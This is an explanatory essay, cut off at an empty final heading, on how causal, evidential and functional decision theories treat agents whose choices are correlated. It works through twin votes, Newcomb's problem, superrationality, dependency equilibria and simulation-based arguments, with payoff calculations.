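# Causal decision theory among agents who reason alike: estimating another agent's choice before acting

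## Causal decision theory and agents who reason alike

Causal decision theory is the view that an agent should choose the option with the best expected effects. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s for situations in which an act is evidence of something good or bad that it does not cause. Two agents who reason alike are in such a situation, because each one's choice is evidence of the other's but does not cause it. To choose well, an agent has to decide how to use that evidence, if at all.

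The problem arises even in a vote between two agents. They sit in separate rooms, and each votes yes or no. A yes vote lowers the voter's payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2. A no vote changes neither payoff. The first agent's payoffs are as follows, and the second agent's are the mirror image.

| | Other votes yes | Other votes no |
|---|---|---|
| **She votes yes** | 1 | −1 |
| **She votes no** | 2 | 0 |

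This case, the costly-favour vote, is a prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory. Each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does.

Now suppose that the two agents are twins, meaning that they reason about the same problem in the same way, or nearly so, and each knows this. Their choices will tend to match because they have a common cause, an earlier fact that influences both, such as a shared upbringing or method of reasoning. Choices that match because of a common cause, without either affecting the other, are correlated choices. Each twin can be fairly sure that the two votes will be the same. Should that lead her to vote yes?

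### Two formulas

An agent's credence in a claim is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability. An option's expected utility is an average of how good its possible outcomes would be for her, weighted by her credences. Causal and evidential decision theorists agree that she should choose the option with the highest expected utility, but they disagree about which credences to use as weights.

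Dominance reasoning, which favors an option that is better whatever the other agent does, would avoid the question but can go badly wrong. In the vote, voting no dominates voting yes (2 beats 1, and 0 beats −1). *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes a student who notices that she will have more fun without studying whether she passes or fails her exam, and concludes that she should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as fixed, when studying raises the chance of it. In the chapter's example, she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% if she does not. Passing is worth 1 with study and 5 without, and failing is worth −8 with study and −2 without. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1, against −0.6 for not studying.

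So dominance is a safe guide only where the states of the world are independent of the act, which can mean two things. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if learning of the act would not change one's credence in the state. It is causally independent if the act has no influence on it. The student's exam result is not independent of the act in either sense, while a twin's vote is causally but not probabilistically independent.

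Evidential decision theory, the view that an agent should choose the option that would be the best news about how things will turn out, takes the first kind of independence as the one that counts. Where it is missing, the evidential rule makes up for it by weighting each state by its credence *given* the act:

V(A) = sum over states S of P(S given A) × u(S and A)

David Lewis's causal formula, from 1981, looks almost the same. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out, it is:

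EU(A) = sum over hypotheses K of P(K) × u(K and A)

Each K is a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend on what she does now. She usually does not know which account is true, so she divides her credence among several. To evaluate an option A, she considers how good things would be if she did A and K were true, then averages over the Ks, weighting each by her credence P(K). The weights are the same for every option because each K already includes whatever influence her act has, and she has no influence over which K is true.

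In the costly-favour vote, only two dependency hypotheses matter. Either her twin votes yes whichever way she votes, or her twin votes no whichever way she votes. Suppose the wall between the rooms had a window, and she gave credence q to a third hypothesis, that her twin will look at her vote and copy it. If that is true, voting yes gets her 1 and voting no gets her 0. On either of the other hypotheses, voting yes leaves her 1 worse off than voting no. She should therefore vote yes if q is above 1/2. Causal decision theory allows cooperation when it has this sort of effect. But there is no window, so q is zero. "We will probably vote the same way" is not a dependency hypothesis, because it leaves open what her twin would have done had she voted differently.

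### The vote worked both ways

Let p be her credence that her twin votes yes. The causal rule has her hold this number constant while she compares her options, so p is a fixed estimate. The sums are short:

EU(yes) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

EU(no) = p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p

The expected value of voting no is exactly 1 higher than that of voting yes at every value of p. If she is 90% confident that her twin votes yes, the expected values are 0.8 for yes and 1.8 for no; if she is 10% confident, they are −0.8 and 0.2. The difference is the 1 she gives up by voting yes. Her vote doesn't affect whether she receives the 2, so the chance of receiving it adds the same amount to both expected values.

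The margin is constant only for payoffs of this shape. In the textbook chapter's more traditional prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and her partner gets eight years. A prisoner with credence p that her partner will confess can expect to save 2p + 1 years by confessing, which is between one and three years. Confessing is therefore better whatever her estimate, which affects only the size of the saving.

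For the evidential rule, let r be the probability that the two votes match, and suppose it is the same whichever way she votes. Her credence that her twin votes yes is r if she votes yes and 1 − r if she votes no:

V(yes) = r × 1 + (1 − r) × (−1) = 2r − 1

V(no) = (1 − r) × 2 + r × 0 = 2 − 2r

The evidential rule favours yes when 4r is greater than 3, that is, when r is above 3/4. At r = 0.9, yes is worth 0.8 and no is worth 0.2. At r = 0.6, yes is worth 0.2 and no is worth 0.8, so the evidential rule favours no, as the causal rule does. In the prison example, the partners make the same choice with probability 0.8, and staying silent has an evidential value of −2.4 years, compared with −4 for confessing.

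Her credence that her twin will vote yes is r if she votes yes and 1 − r if she votes no, a difference of 2r − 1. Her twin's yes adds 2 to her payoff and her own yes subtracts 1, so for a yes vote to raise her expected payoff on these credences, the difference has to be larger than 1/2, which means r has to be larger than 3/4. This is the same condition as the one for the window. An evidential agent treats the difference as a causal agent would treat a 2r − 1 chance that her twin will see her vote and copy it. Causal decision theorists regard that as a mistake, since nothing passes between the rooms. Their opponents reply that evidential agents tend to end up better off, and philosophers have not settled the matter.

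### What the causal agent sets aside

The causal agent sets aside only the evidence that her own act gives about her twin's act, and only while she compares her options. She can still use her twin's similarity to her to estimate p. If she learns that nine in ten agents with her training vote no in cases like this, and that her twin had the same training, then 0.1 is a sensible estimate. But she may not use 0.9 in the calculation for yes and 0.1 in the calculation for no.

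Causal diagrams show precisely how evidential and causal agents differ. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) consider two programs with identical source code that play a prisoner's dilemma. In their diagram, the code is a common cause, with an arrow to each program's policy and another from each policy to that program's act. An evidential agent *conditions* on her act. She supposes she has learned that she cooperates, reasons back along the arrows to the code, and then forward to her twin. A causal agent *intervenes* on her act, treating it as if something outside the system had set it. This removes the arrow into the act, so the act carries no information about the code or her twin.

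Robert Nozick, the philosopher who brought problems of this kind into the literature, had an example meant to show that one should sometimes obviously ignore good information. He retold it in Martin Gardner's 1974 column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S carried a gene that kills its bearers in their thirties and also inclines them to scholarship, while T did not have it. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to one in baseball. He reasons that if he becomes an academic he probably has the gene, whereas if he becomes a ballplayer T is probably his father, so he picks baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". Although the man may properly revise his estimate of who his father was in light of his choice, the choice has no effect on who his father was.

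Nozick wrote that anyone who offers a clear case as a parallel to a hard one must also explain why the hard one is hard. Many people find the twins' vote much less clear than the choice between baseball and the university, and the parallel alone does not explain why.

### Newcomb's problem and the origin of the theory

The hard case Nozick had in mind was Newcomb's problem, which he published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted she would take that box alone.

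Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, so dominance favours taking both. Suppose, though, that she is 95% confident that the forecast is right. Weighting the payoffs by her credences given each act, as in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, makes the opaque box alone worth $950,000 and both boxes worth $51,000. The two principles had seemed equally safe, but here they conflict. Readers were also divided when Gardner presented the problem in *Scientific American* in July 1973. Of the first 148 who wrote in with attempts to resolve it, 89 would take only the opaque box and 37 would take both.

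Robert Stalnaker found a way to keep the principle of maximising expected utility and still take both boxes. In a letter of May 1972, later published as Stalnaker (1980), *Letter to David Lewis*, he proposed weighting each outcome by the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, this would happen". Taking one box would not put money in it, so the probability of "if I took one box, the million would be there" is the probability that the million is there. The same is true of taking both. He wrote that doing something because it is evidence of a good state is acting to change the evidence while knowing that one is not changing the facts.

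Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed this idea in print in 1978. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they distinguished an act's value as news from its utility as a means to the agent's goals, and defined the causal and evidential theories. Lewis's dependency hypotheses, published three years later, avoid a difficulty with the conditionals. If someone is deciding whether to toss a coin, it may be true neither that the coin would land heads if tossed nor that it would land tails, so the probabilities of the two conditionals need not add up to one. Lewis wrote in that paper, reprinted as Lewis (1988), *Causal decision theory*, that causal decision theorists share one idea and differ mainly in emphasis and formulation. He also gave their complaint against the evidential rule its usual wording, that it recommends an irrational policy of "managing the news".

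Lewis also argued that all this bears on ordinary dealings between people. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) restates the dilemma with the payoffs from Newcomb's problem. Each of two prisoners may take $1,000 or decline it, and if either declines, the other receives $1,000,000. This is a costly-favour vote with larger stakes. Each prisoner gets her million if and only if her partner declines the thousand, just as Newcomb's agent gets hers if and only if the predictor forecast that she would leave the thousand behind.

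Lewis treated a partner as a kind of predictor by removing the inessential features of the prediction. The prediction need not come before the choice, provided that the choice cannot influence it, and nobody need actually make it. The million only has to depend on some process whose outcome *could* support a prediction. The best such process is a simulation, which puts a replica of the agent in a replica of her situation to see what the replica does. The most easily available replica of a person is another person in the same position, such as a fellow prisoner.

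Lewis showed that the evidential and causal rules often disagree even when a prisoner's counterpart is a poor replica of her. They disagree when the average of two credences, that the prisoners will choose alike if she takes the thousand and that they will choose alike if she declines it, exceeds (1 + c)/2, where c is the smaller sum divided by the larger. With a thousand and a million, the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. In the costly-favour vote, c is 1/2, which gives the 3/4 found above. Below the threshold, both rules recommend taking the money. Above it, the evidential rule recommends declining, but Lewis would still take the money, however alike the two prisoners might be.

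Stalnaker noted in his letter that an agent who has taken both boxes should then be willing to bet that the million is not there. The same holds for the vote. If an agent thinks the votes match with probability 0.9 and she has just voted no, she should be 90% confident that her twin voted no as well. Before she votes, her credence about her twin also depends on how she expects to vote. If she is x confident that she will vote yes, and she thinks the votes match with probability r, then her credence that her twin will vote yes is p = rx + (1 − r)(1 − x). With r at 0.9, p is 0.1 if she is sure that she will vote no, 0.9 if she is sure that she will vote yes, and 0.5 if she has no idea.

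In the costly-favour vote this does no harm, because voting no is better at every p. But when voting yes is better only if the other agent also votes yes, the right choice depends on p, and Lewis's formula takes P(K) as an input without providing a way to estimate it. If an agent would need to know her own vote to estimate her twin's, and needs that estimate to decide her own vote, she has to get p some other way.

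## Arguments for and against ignoring the correlation

In the costly-favour vote, a causal agent votes no however confident she is that her twin votes yes. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Nothing she does now will affect her twin's vote.
2. Whichever way her twin votes, she gets 1 more by voting no than by voting yes.
3. If one option is better than another in every circumstance that might obtain, and she has no influence over which of them does obtain, she should choose the better option.

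It follows that she should vote no.

The first two premises are part of the description of the case, so most of the dispute is about the third. Evidential decision theorists reject it because they trust dominance reasoning only when the act provides no evidence about the circumstances.

One reason to accept the third premise is that more information would not change the advice. Suppose a friend who wants her to do well has seen her twin's ballot. Whether the twin voted yes or no, the friend will hope that she votes no. She can work this out without hearing from the friend, and it would be odd to vote yes knowing that anyone who knew the facts and cared about her interests would want her to vote no. An evidential theorist can agree that she should vote no if the friend tells her how her twin voted, because her own vote would then be no further evidence about her twin's. But the friend has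 not told her, and on the evidence she has, agents who vote yes tend to get more.

### When the votes are certain to match

Some people who would ignore a strong correlation hesitate to ignore a perfect one. If the votes are certain to match, the agent will get 1 if she votes yes and 0 if she votes no, so she can seem to be choosing between 1 and 0.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends ignoring the correlation with an argument from Howard Sobel's 1994 work on Newcomb's problem. An agent who takes only the opaque box from an infallible predictor is certain to get the million, but she would have done better by taking both. Similarly, if both twins vote yes, each gets 1 but would have got 2 by voting no, because the other would still have voted yes.

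The reply depends on how we read "would have". One could also say that if she had voted no, her twin would have voted no as well, since the two always agree. Philosophers call this reading "backtracking" because it involves reasoning back from her vote to its causes. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, allows that such a reading can become available when a predictor is very reliable, though he thinks the ordinary reading remains. On the ordinary reading, voting no has the same advantage even when a match is certain, so certainty gives a causal theorist no reason to change her mind. But if someone doubts that the ordinary reading is the right guide to action, this reply gives them no reason to trust it.

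### Superrationality

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, thought that good reasoners in this position would cooperate because they would see that they would all reach the same conclusion. He described trying the idea on twenty friends in a June 1983 magazine column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985). Each friend had to choose once between cooperating and defecting, and the choice would count in a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator nothing. Everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter told them not to consult each other and to try only to make as much money as possible for themselves.

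He argues that if reasoning alone settles what to do, it must settle it the same way for everyone. Two children in different counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 if they do it correctly, and neither has to influence the other. So if the players are all rational, they will either all cooperate or all defect. Each prefers the $57 they get if all cooperate to the $19 they get if all defect, so cooperating must be the rational choice.

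Hofstadter thought this would hold even if the other players' answers were already on the table in sealed envelopes. A child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 will then expect 39 in the other children's envelopes, without thinking that the numbers inside have changed. In the same way, a player who switches from defecting to cooperating changes only her beliefs about what the others have written. Hofstadter called players *superrational* if they are rational, count on each other to be rational, count on each other to count on this, and so on.

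Fourteen of the friends defected and got $43 each, and the six who cooperated got $15 each. Hofstadter complained that even some of the cooperators had the wrong reasons, such as one who did not want a magazine to report that he had defected. One defector, Scott Buresh, had noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, and guessed that about a third of the others would do so. This was a good estimate, but under causal decision theory it made no difference to what he should do, since defecting pays more however many people cooperate. Hofstadter objected that Buresh had not allowed for the others making the same calculation.

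A causal decision theorist can accept most of Hofstadter's argument. She can agree that there is one rational choice and that all rational players will make it, but still think that choice is to defect. She rejects the step from "we would all be better off if cooperating were rational" to "cooperating is rational". Children doing a division problem cannot change the answer by considering which number would be nicest for everyone. Hofstadter himself insisted that his players could not choose the answer, only work it out, which makes it harder to see why the benefits of everyone cooperating should affect it. He needs a further premise, that when players are in identical positions, the rational choice is whichever would be best if they all made it. The causal theorist denies that premise.

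The same premise sometimes leads to randomising. In another of Hofstadter's examples, a trillionaire offers a billion dollars to whichever of twenty people sends him a telegram, provided that exactly one does. Nobody wins if they all send one or if none of them does. The best rule for all twenty to follow is to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if a particular number comes up, which gives each of them a chance of just under 2% of winning. But someone whose roll fails has nothing to lose by sending a telegram anyway. Hofstadter replied that a person who would do this never really decided to abide by the die. He may be right about what such a decision involves, but his reply doesn't give someone whose roll fails a reason to abide by it.

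### Identical programs

Hofstadter's friends could reasonably doubt that they all thought alike. That doubt doesn't arise with two copies of a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input. Suppose someone runs the copies far apart and gives them exactly the same inputs. Each can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself, and each has the sole goal of getting money for itself.

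The copies cannot make different choices. Even if one stood to gain ten million dollars by choosing differently from the other, it would fail, because the other would think of any trick it thought of. When a copy reasons that it would do better to take the thousand if the other sends the million, it is considering an outcome that cannot happen. Only two of the four outcomes in the payoff table are possible, and the copy gets the better one by sending the million.

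Causal expected utilities also look strange here. Suppose the two copies face the costly-favour vote, and one is 1% confident that the other will vote yes. If it holds this estimate fixed, its expected utility is −0.98 for voting yes and 0.02 for voting no. But it knows that it will get 1 if it votes yes and 0 if it votes no. It seems perverse for the copy to base its decision on two figures when it knows it will get neither.

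A causal theorist can say that these figures are meant to rank the options given how things already stand, not to forecast outcomes. A forecast that supposes a yes vote includes good news that the vote did not cause. She can also question the appeal to impossibility. If the world is deterministic, the past and the laws of nature allow only one option in any decision, including whether to take an umbrella. We still consider what would happen if we left the umbrella at home, perhaps by imagining that our brains had worked slightly differently just beforehand. If we imagine a similar slight difference in one computer and leave the other unchanged, the programs make different choices.

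Her opponents will ask why the difference should be in only one computer. The copies run the same program, so if we imagine instead that the *program* leads to a yes vote, both copies vote yes. The two sides disagree about what an agent should imagine changing when she considers an option she may not take, so the fact that the copies' votes cannot differ does not settle the dispute by itself.

The intuition in favour of cooperating is strongest when the two copies would share even their whims. It weakens if the copying introduces small errors, or if one copy sees a red hat and the other a blue one, because their more arbitrary impulses may then differ. Their votes might still match when real money is at stake, but that would depend on how they respond to those stakes, which someone would have to investigate.

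### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat an agent's decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes in beliefs and goals and returns a choice. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the two displays *subjunctively depend* on the same function. They propose that an agent should consider each output her function might have, work out what would follow if it had that output everywhere it is computed, and choose the best. In the vote, a functional agent's twin is computing the same function, so a yes gets her 1 and a no gets her 0, and she votes yes.

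Evidential agents also vote yes if the match is likely enough, but the two theories differ about other correlations. In a standard example, similar to Nozick's case of the inherited gene, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the usual account, the evidential rule tells an agent not to smoke. The causal and functional rules tell her to smoke if she enjoys it, since the lesion does not compute her decision.

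Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction by considering what a causal agent would commit herself to in advance. If, before the predictor made its forecast, someone offered to bind her to taking one box, she would accept, because the commitment would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. If someone offered to bind her to not smoking, she would refuse, because the commitment would not affect whether she has the lesion. They conclude that this difference between predictors and lesions matters to decisions, and that an agent should take account of it even without a chance to commit herself.

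Suppose the twins are not exactly alike. Let s be the agent's credence that her twin's vote comes from the same function as her own, and suppose the twin's vote otherwise has nothing to do with her reasoning. Voting yes gets her 1 more than voting no if the function is shared and 1 less if it is not, so she should vote yes if s is above 1/2. This is the same threshold as for a twin who might see her vote and copy it. Now suppose the votes match mainly because both agents have taken a drug that pushes people towards one vote or the other. Then s could be close to zero even if the probability of a match, r, was above 3/4. The functional rule would favour no and the evidential rule would favour yes, unless the agent could already tell from her own inclinations what the drug had done.

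Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. One of his main objections is to the supposition at the centre of the theory. If the function in fact outputs no, an agent evaluating a yes vote must suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not have, which is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7337. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from such a false statement, so she could not use it to judge one result more likely than another. She also needs to know whether supposing a different output for this problem changes the function's outputs for other problems. Yudkowsky and Soares say that how to make such suppositions is an open question. Schwarz suggests that they could have used a more ordinary supposition, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses A here", which is at least possibly true.

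The objection is more serious for people than for exact twins, where it is fairly clear what answer the theory's defenders want. Two people who reason alike are not running identical code, and the number s is only as meaningful as the idea that they compute the same function.

### Who ends up better off

The simplest argument against causal decision theory is that if its followers were rational, they wouldn't end up poorer than other agents. Two causal agents who face each other in the costly-favour vote get 0 each, while two evidential or functional agents who know that they are twins get 1 each. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, while people who take both usually leave with a thousand.

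Causal theorists usually reply that these situations reward irrationality. An agent who votes yes gets 1 because her *twin* votes yes, and she would have got more by voting no. Among agents whose twins vote yes, those who vote no get more, and the same is true among agents whose twins vote no. Yes-voters do better on average only because they are more often paired with other yes-voters.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a situation can reward a bad method. If a predictor paid people for following the rule "choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet" and punished everyone else, they agree that the rule's success would prove nothing. But they think Newcomb's problem is different, because the predictor responds only to *what* an agent will choose, and any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box. The complaint that the problem rewards irrationality seems to fit the twins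 even less well, since nobody in that case predicts anything or hands out prizes for irrationality. On the other hand, two strangers who both vote no also get 0, and the usual view in game theory is that each has chosen correctly. They both do badly because each can help the other but gains nothing by doing so.

Schwarz argues that the question of who does better has no neutral answer. Suppose a blackmailer will keep a man's ruinous secret for a single payment of one dollar. A causal agent pays, while a functional agent refuses and is ruined, because his policy is to refuse and people known to refuse seldom face blackmail. The causal agent does much better if we compare only people who are actually being blackmailed, but the functional agent may do better over a whole life, since he is less likely to be blackmailed.

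But comparing whole lives does not always favour functional agents. In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same decision and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So the theory recommends having children, and he ends up worse off than a causal agent would.

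Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes, in a world like ours, if they followed functional decision theory, but he does not think this makes its recommendations right. If he were designing a successful agent, he would change what it cares about. If each voter valued the other's payoff as much as her own, a yes vote would cost 1 and produce 2, so a causal agent would vote yes whatever she expected the other to do. This is a good way to get cooperation between strangers as well as twins, but it leaves open what a selfish twin should do.

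Another reply is that it can be rational to become someone who acts irrationally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a causal theorist who recommends cultivating a disposition to take one box, because the disposition will cause a favourable prediction, but who maintains that taking one box is still a mistake when the agent chooses. These two views are consistent. Similarly, if an eccentric offered someone a fortune to believe that Paris is in Ohio, it might be rational for her to acquire the belief even though it would be false.

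For the twins, however, the reply depends on timing. If a programmer changes a program before copying it, both copies will have the new disposition, and each will get 1. If one copy changes itself afterwards, this does not cause the other to change. The same restriction applies to predictors. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that if the forecast is based on an agent's DNA at birth, a causal agent would still plan to take both boxes at any later time. Most people discover that they resemble someone long after acquiring the background that makes them alike. If a causal agent learns only then that she has a twin, it is too late for her to gain anything by preparing.

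### Dependency equilibria

Some game theorists have tried to extend the idea of an equilibrium to allow for correlation. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's choice is a best reply to the others' choices. The choices may be random, but they are independent. The only Nash equilibrium of the costly-favour vote is for both agents to vote no.

According to *Dependency equilibria* (2024), Wolfgang Spohn introduced an alternative, the *dependency equilibrium*, in 2003 to show how cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could be rational. It is a probability distribution over combinations of choices, in which the choices may depend on one another. Each agent evaluates an option by her expected payoff *given* that she chooses it. The distribution is an equilibrium if every option with positive probability has at least as high a conditional expected payoff as any other option open to the agent.

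Mutual cooperation nearly satisfies this definition as it stands. If both agents are certain to vote yes, then voting yes gets each of them 1. But voting no has probability zero, so there is no expected payoff given a no vote to compare it with. As *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) explains, the definition has to use a limit in such cases. We start with a distribution in which everything has some probability, such as this one:

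| | Other votes yes | Other votes no |
|---|---|---|
| **She votes yes** | 0.9898 | 0.0001 |
| **She votes no** | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Given that she votes yes, the other agent almost certainly does too, and her expected payoff is 0.9998. Given that she votes no, the other agent votes yes with probability of about 0.01, and her expected payoff is about 0.02. As the probability that both vote no shrinks towards zero, and the probabilities of a mismatch shrink faster still, her expected payoff approaches 1 given a yes vote and 0 given a no vote. Voting yes is better in the limit, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

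Mutual refusal is also a dependency equilibrium. *Elliptic curves in game theory* proves that, under Spohn's definition, every Nash equilibrium of a game with two players and two options each is a dependency equilibrium. There are others in between. For example, if the votes match with probability 3/4 and each agent is equally likely to vote either way, both options are worth 1/2, so neither agent has a reason to prefer one. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) shows more generally that, in its own model, any outcome that is better than a Nash equilibrium for some players and worse for none is a dependency equilibrium. The concept of dependency equilibrium therefore allows cooperation in many cases but doesn't predict it in any of them.

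*Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) describes Nash and dependency equilibria as opposite ends of a range, from players who act independently to players who collaborate completely, and studies games in which only some of the players depend on each other. The causal theorist's objection is about where the dependence comes from, which none of this mathematics specifies. The expected payoff given a yes vote is the figure an evidential agent uses. If the players' acts influence each other in a causal loop, as *Dependency equilibria* suggests in explaining Spohn's idea, the first premise of the causal argument is false and even a causal agent may cooperate, but twins in separate rooms are not in such a loop.

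### The simulation argument

A causal agent might also cooperate because she is unsure whether she is real or simulated. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes its forecast by running a detailed simulation of the agent. The simulated agent also seems to see two boxes, and she cannot tell from her experience that she is not the real one. If she is in the simulation, taking one box will *cause* the predictor to put a million dollars in the real agent's box. If she is the real agent, taking one box will cost her $1,000. Cooper and colleagues calculate that if she gives each possibility a credence of 1/2, taking one box is worth $499,500 more than taking both, counting only causal effects.

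The same reasoning applies to the costly-favour vote if the other agent decides how to vote by simulating her and copying the result. If she is the simulation, voting yes gives the real agent 2. If she is the real agent, she loses 1 by voting yes. If she considers the two equally likely, voting yes is better by 1/2 in expectation.

The argument assumes that the simulated agent cares about what happens to the real one. If she cares only about herself, and expects to stop existing when the simulation ends, neither vote does her any good. A selfish agent who does not know which of the two she is should therefore vote no, because her vote matters to her only if she is real. Cooper and colleagues make the assumption the argument needs by giving the agent a single measure of how well things turn out, whichever instance of her is acting. Without it, uncertainty about identity does not help ordinary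 twins either, because a selfish twin who does not know which of the two she is still knows that she will get 1 more by voting no.

A second assumption is about how she divides her credence. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor who tosses a coin, guesses at random if it lands heads, and runs a simulation if it lands tails, so that the forecast is right 75% of the time. The agent could be in one of three situations: real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails. "Thirders" give each a credence of 1/3. "Halfers" keep the credence in tails at 1/2 and split it equally between the two tails situations, so their credence in being simulated is 1/4. With a million dollars at stake, both should take one box.

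The choice between the two methods matters in the costly-favour vote. Suppose the other agent uses the same coin to decide whether to vote at random or to simulate her and copy the result. Voting yes is better if her credence in being simulated is above 1/3, so a halfer should vote no, while a thirder is indifferent. The votes match with probability 3/4, the point at which an evidential agent is also indifferent. More generally, if the chance of a simulation is t, a thirder should vote yes when t is above 1/2, and a halfer when t is above 2/3.

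Cooper and colleagues explain why thirders and evidential reasoning agree. They choose the best policy to have, judging each by what it would be evidence for, and look for beliefs about self-location that would lead a causal agent to accept it. Such beliefs exist when the other agent's behaviour depends smoothly enough on hers. However, the agent may have to treat someone who merely resembles her as though that person were running simulations of her, which is a large assumption to make about a twin. Cooper and colleagues suggest that this might be justified because an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is certain to act as she does.

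Even then, the best policy may be only one of several that a causal agent could accept. In one of their examples, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora. Theodora has to decide twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates on both occasions. Her chance of cooperating each time depends on Dorothea's, and Dorothea can model this dependence as a noisy majority vote among three simulations of herself. Dorothea then has a credence of 6/7 that she is in one of these simulations. If she expects to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is the best policy available, she has no causal reason to do anything else. But she also has no causal reason to do anything else if she expects to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy available, or if she expects to defect for certain.

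The method also has a limit that a better account of self-location could not remove. If a tiny change in the agent's policy can make another agent's behaviour change abruptly, then in some problems no reasonable beliefs about where she is will lead a causal agent to accept the best policy. Cooper and colleagues count her beliefs as reasonable, roughly, if she gives some credence to being each exact copy of herself who might exist, and none to being in a situation that is certain not to arise.

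### What philosophers think

Professional philosophers remain divided about Newcomb's problem. In the most recent large survey, from 2020, 39.03% of the 1,071 respondents accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31.19% taking one, and 30.81% other answers (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*). Respondents could accept or lean towards more than one answer. Another 714 people skipped the question or said they did not know enough about it. PhilPapers warns against comparing the figures directly with those from its 2009 survey, which used a different population and different rules.

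Specialists lean more heavily towards the causal answer. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that, of 48 decision theorists, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one, or about 35 people against 10. They have presumably thought harder about the arguments than most of their colleagues, which is some reason to give their view more weight. But people who find causal reasoning natural may also be more likely to specialise in decision theory, or specialists may have learned the subject from teachers who accepted the causal view, and we can't tell from the percentages which explanation is right.

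Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, describe their survey's results as a "snapshot" of some central debates. The results are good evidence that informed people still disagree, but weaker evidence about who is right. They are even weaker evidence about twins, because the question was only about Newcomb's problem. A philosopher who would take one box when facing a nearly infallible predictor might still vote no against a person who merely thinks as she does.

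## Estimating the other agent's vote before acting

In the costly-favour vote, a causal agent does not need to estimate her twin's vote, because voting no gains her 1 whatever her twin does. She needs an estimate when the better option depends on how the other agent votes, as it does in the next two votes, although she still cannot influence her twin.

### When the estimate matters

In the both-needed vote, each agent gets 10 if both vote yes. An agent who votes yes alone loses 4, and an agent who votes no gets 0.

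| | Other votes yes | Other votes no |
|---|---|---|
| **She votes yes** | 10 | −4 |
| **She votes no** | 0 | 0 |

If p is her credence that her twin votes yes, the causal rule gives:

EU(yes) = p × 10 + (1 − p) × (−4) = 14p − 4

EU(no) = 0

Voting yes is better when p is above 2/7, or about 0.29. She should therefore vote yes even if she thinks her twin is twice as likely to vote no as yes.

In the one-suffices vote, each agent gains 10 if at least one of them votes yes, and each agent who votes yes loses 4, whether or not that vote was needed.

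| | Other votes yes | Other votes no |
|---|---|---|
| **She votes yes** | 6 | 6 |
| **She votes no** | 10 | 0 |

Voting yes is worth 6 for certain and voting no is worth 10p, so yes is better when p is below 0.6. A high estimate of p is therefore a reason to vote no here, although it is a reason to vote yes when both votes are needed.

The estimate does not have to be precise. An agent who can say only that p is between 0.4 and 0.9 knows enough to vote yes in the both-needed vote, but not enough to decide the one-suffices vote.

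### The same credences, different votes

Suppose an agent facing the both-needed vote has these credences about how the two of them will vote:

| | Twin votes yes | Twin votes no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She votes yes** | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| **She votes no** | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| **Total** | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |

She is 96% confident that the votes will match, mainly because she expects both of them to vote no. Her credence that her twin votes yes is 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.2. If she is a causal agent, she uses this same estimate whichever vote she is considering. Voting yes is then worth 10 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.8 = −1.2, so she votes no.

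An evidential agent with the same table calculates how likely her twin is to vote yes *given* that she does, which is 0.18 / 0.20 = 0.9. Voting yes is then worth 10 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = 8.6, so she votes yes.

The causal agent cannot appeal to dominance here, because her better vote is whichever one her twin cast. Her case for voting no rests entirely on her estimate of 0.2 for the probability that the twin voted yes, which is less than 0.09 below the threshold. A little more evidence could reverse her decision, so it matters where the estimate came from.

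### Where an estimate can come from

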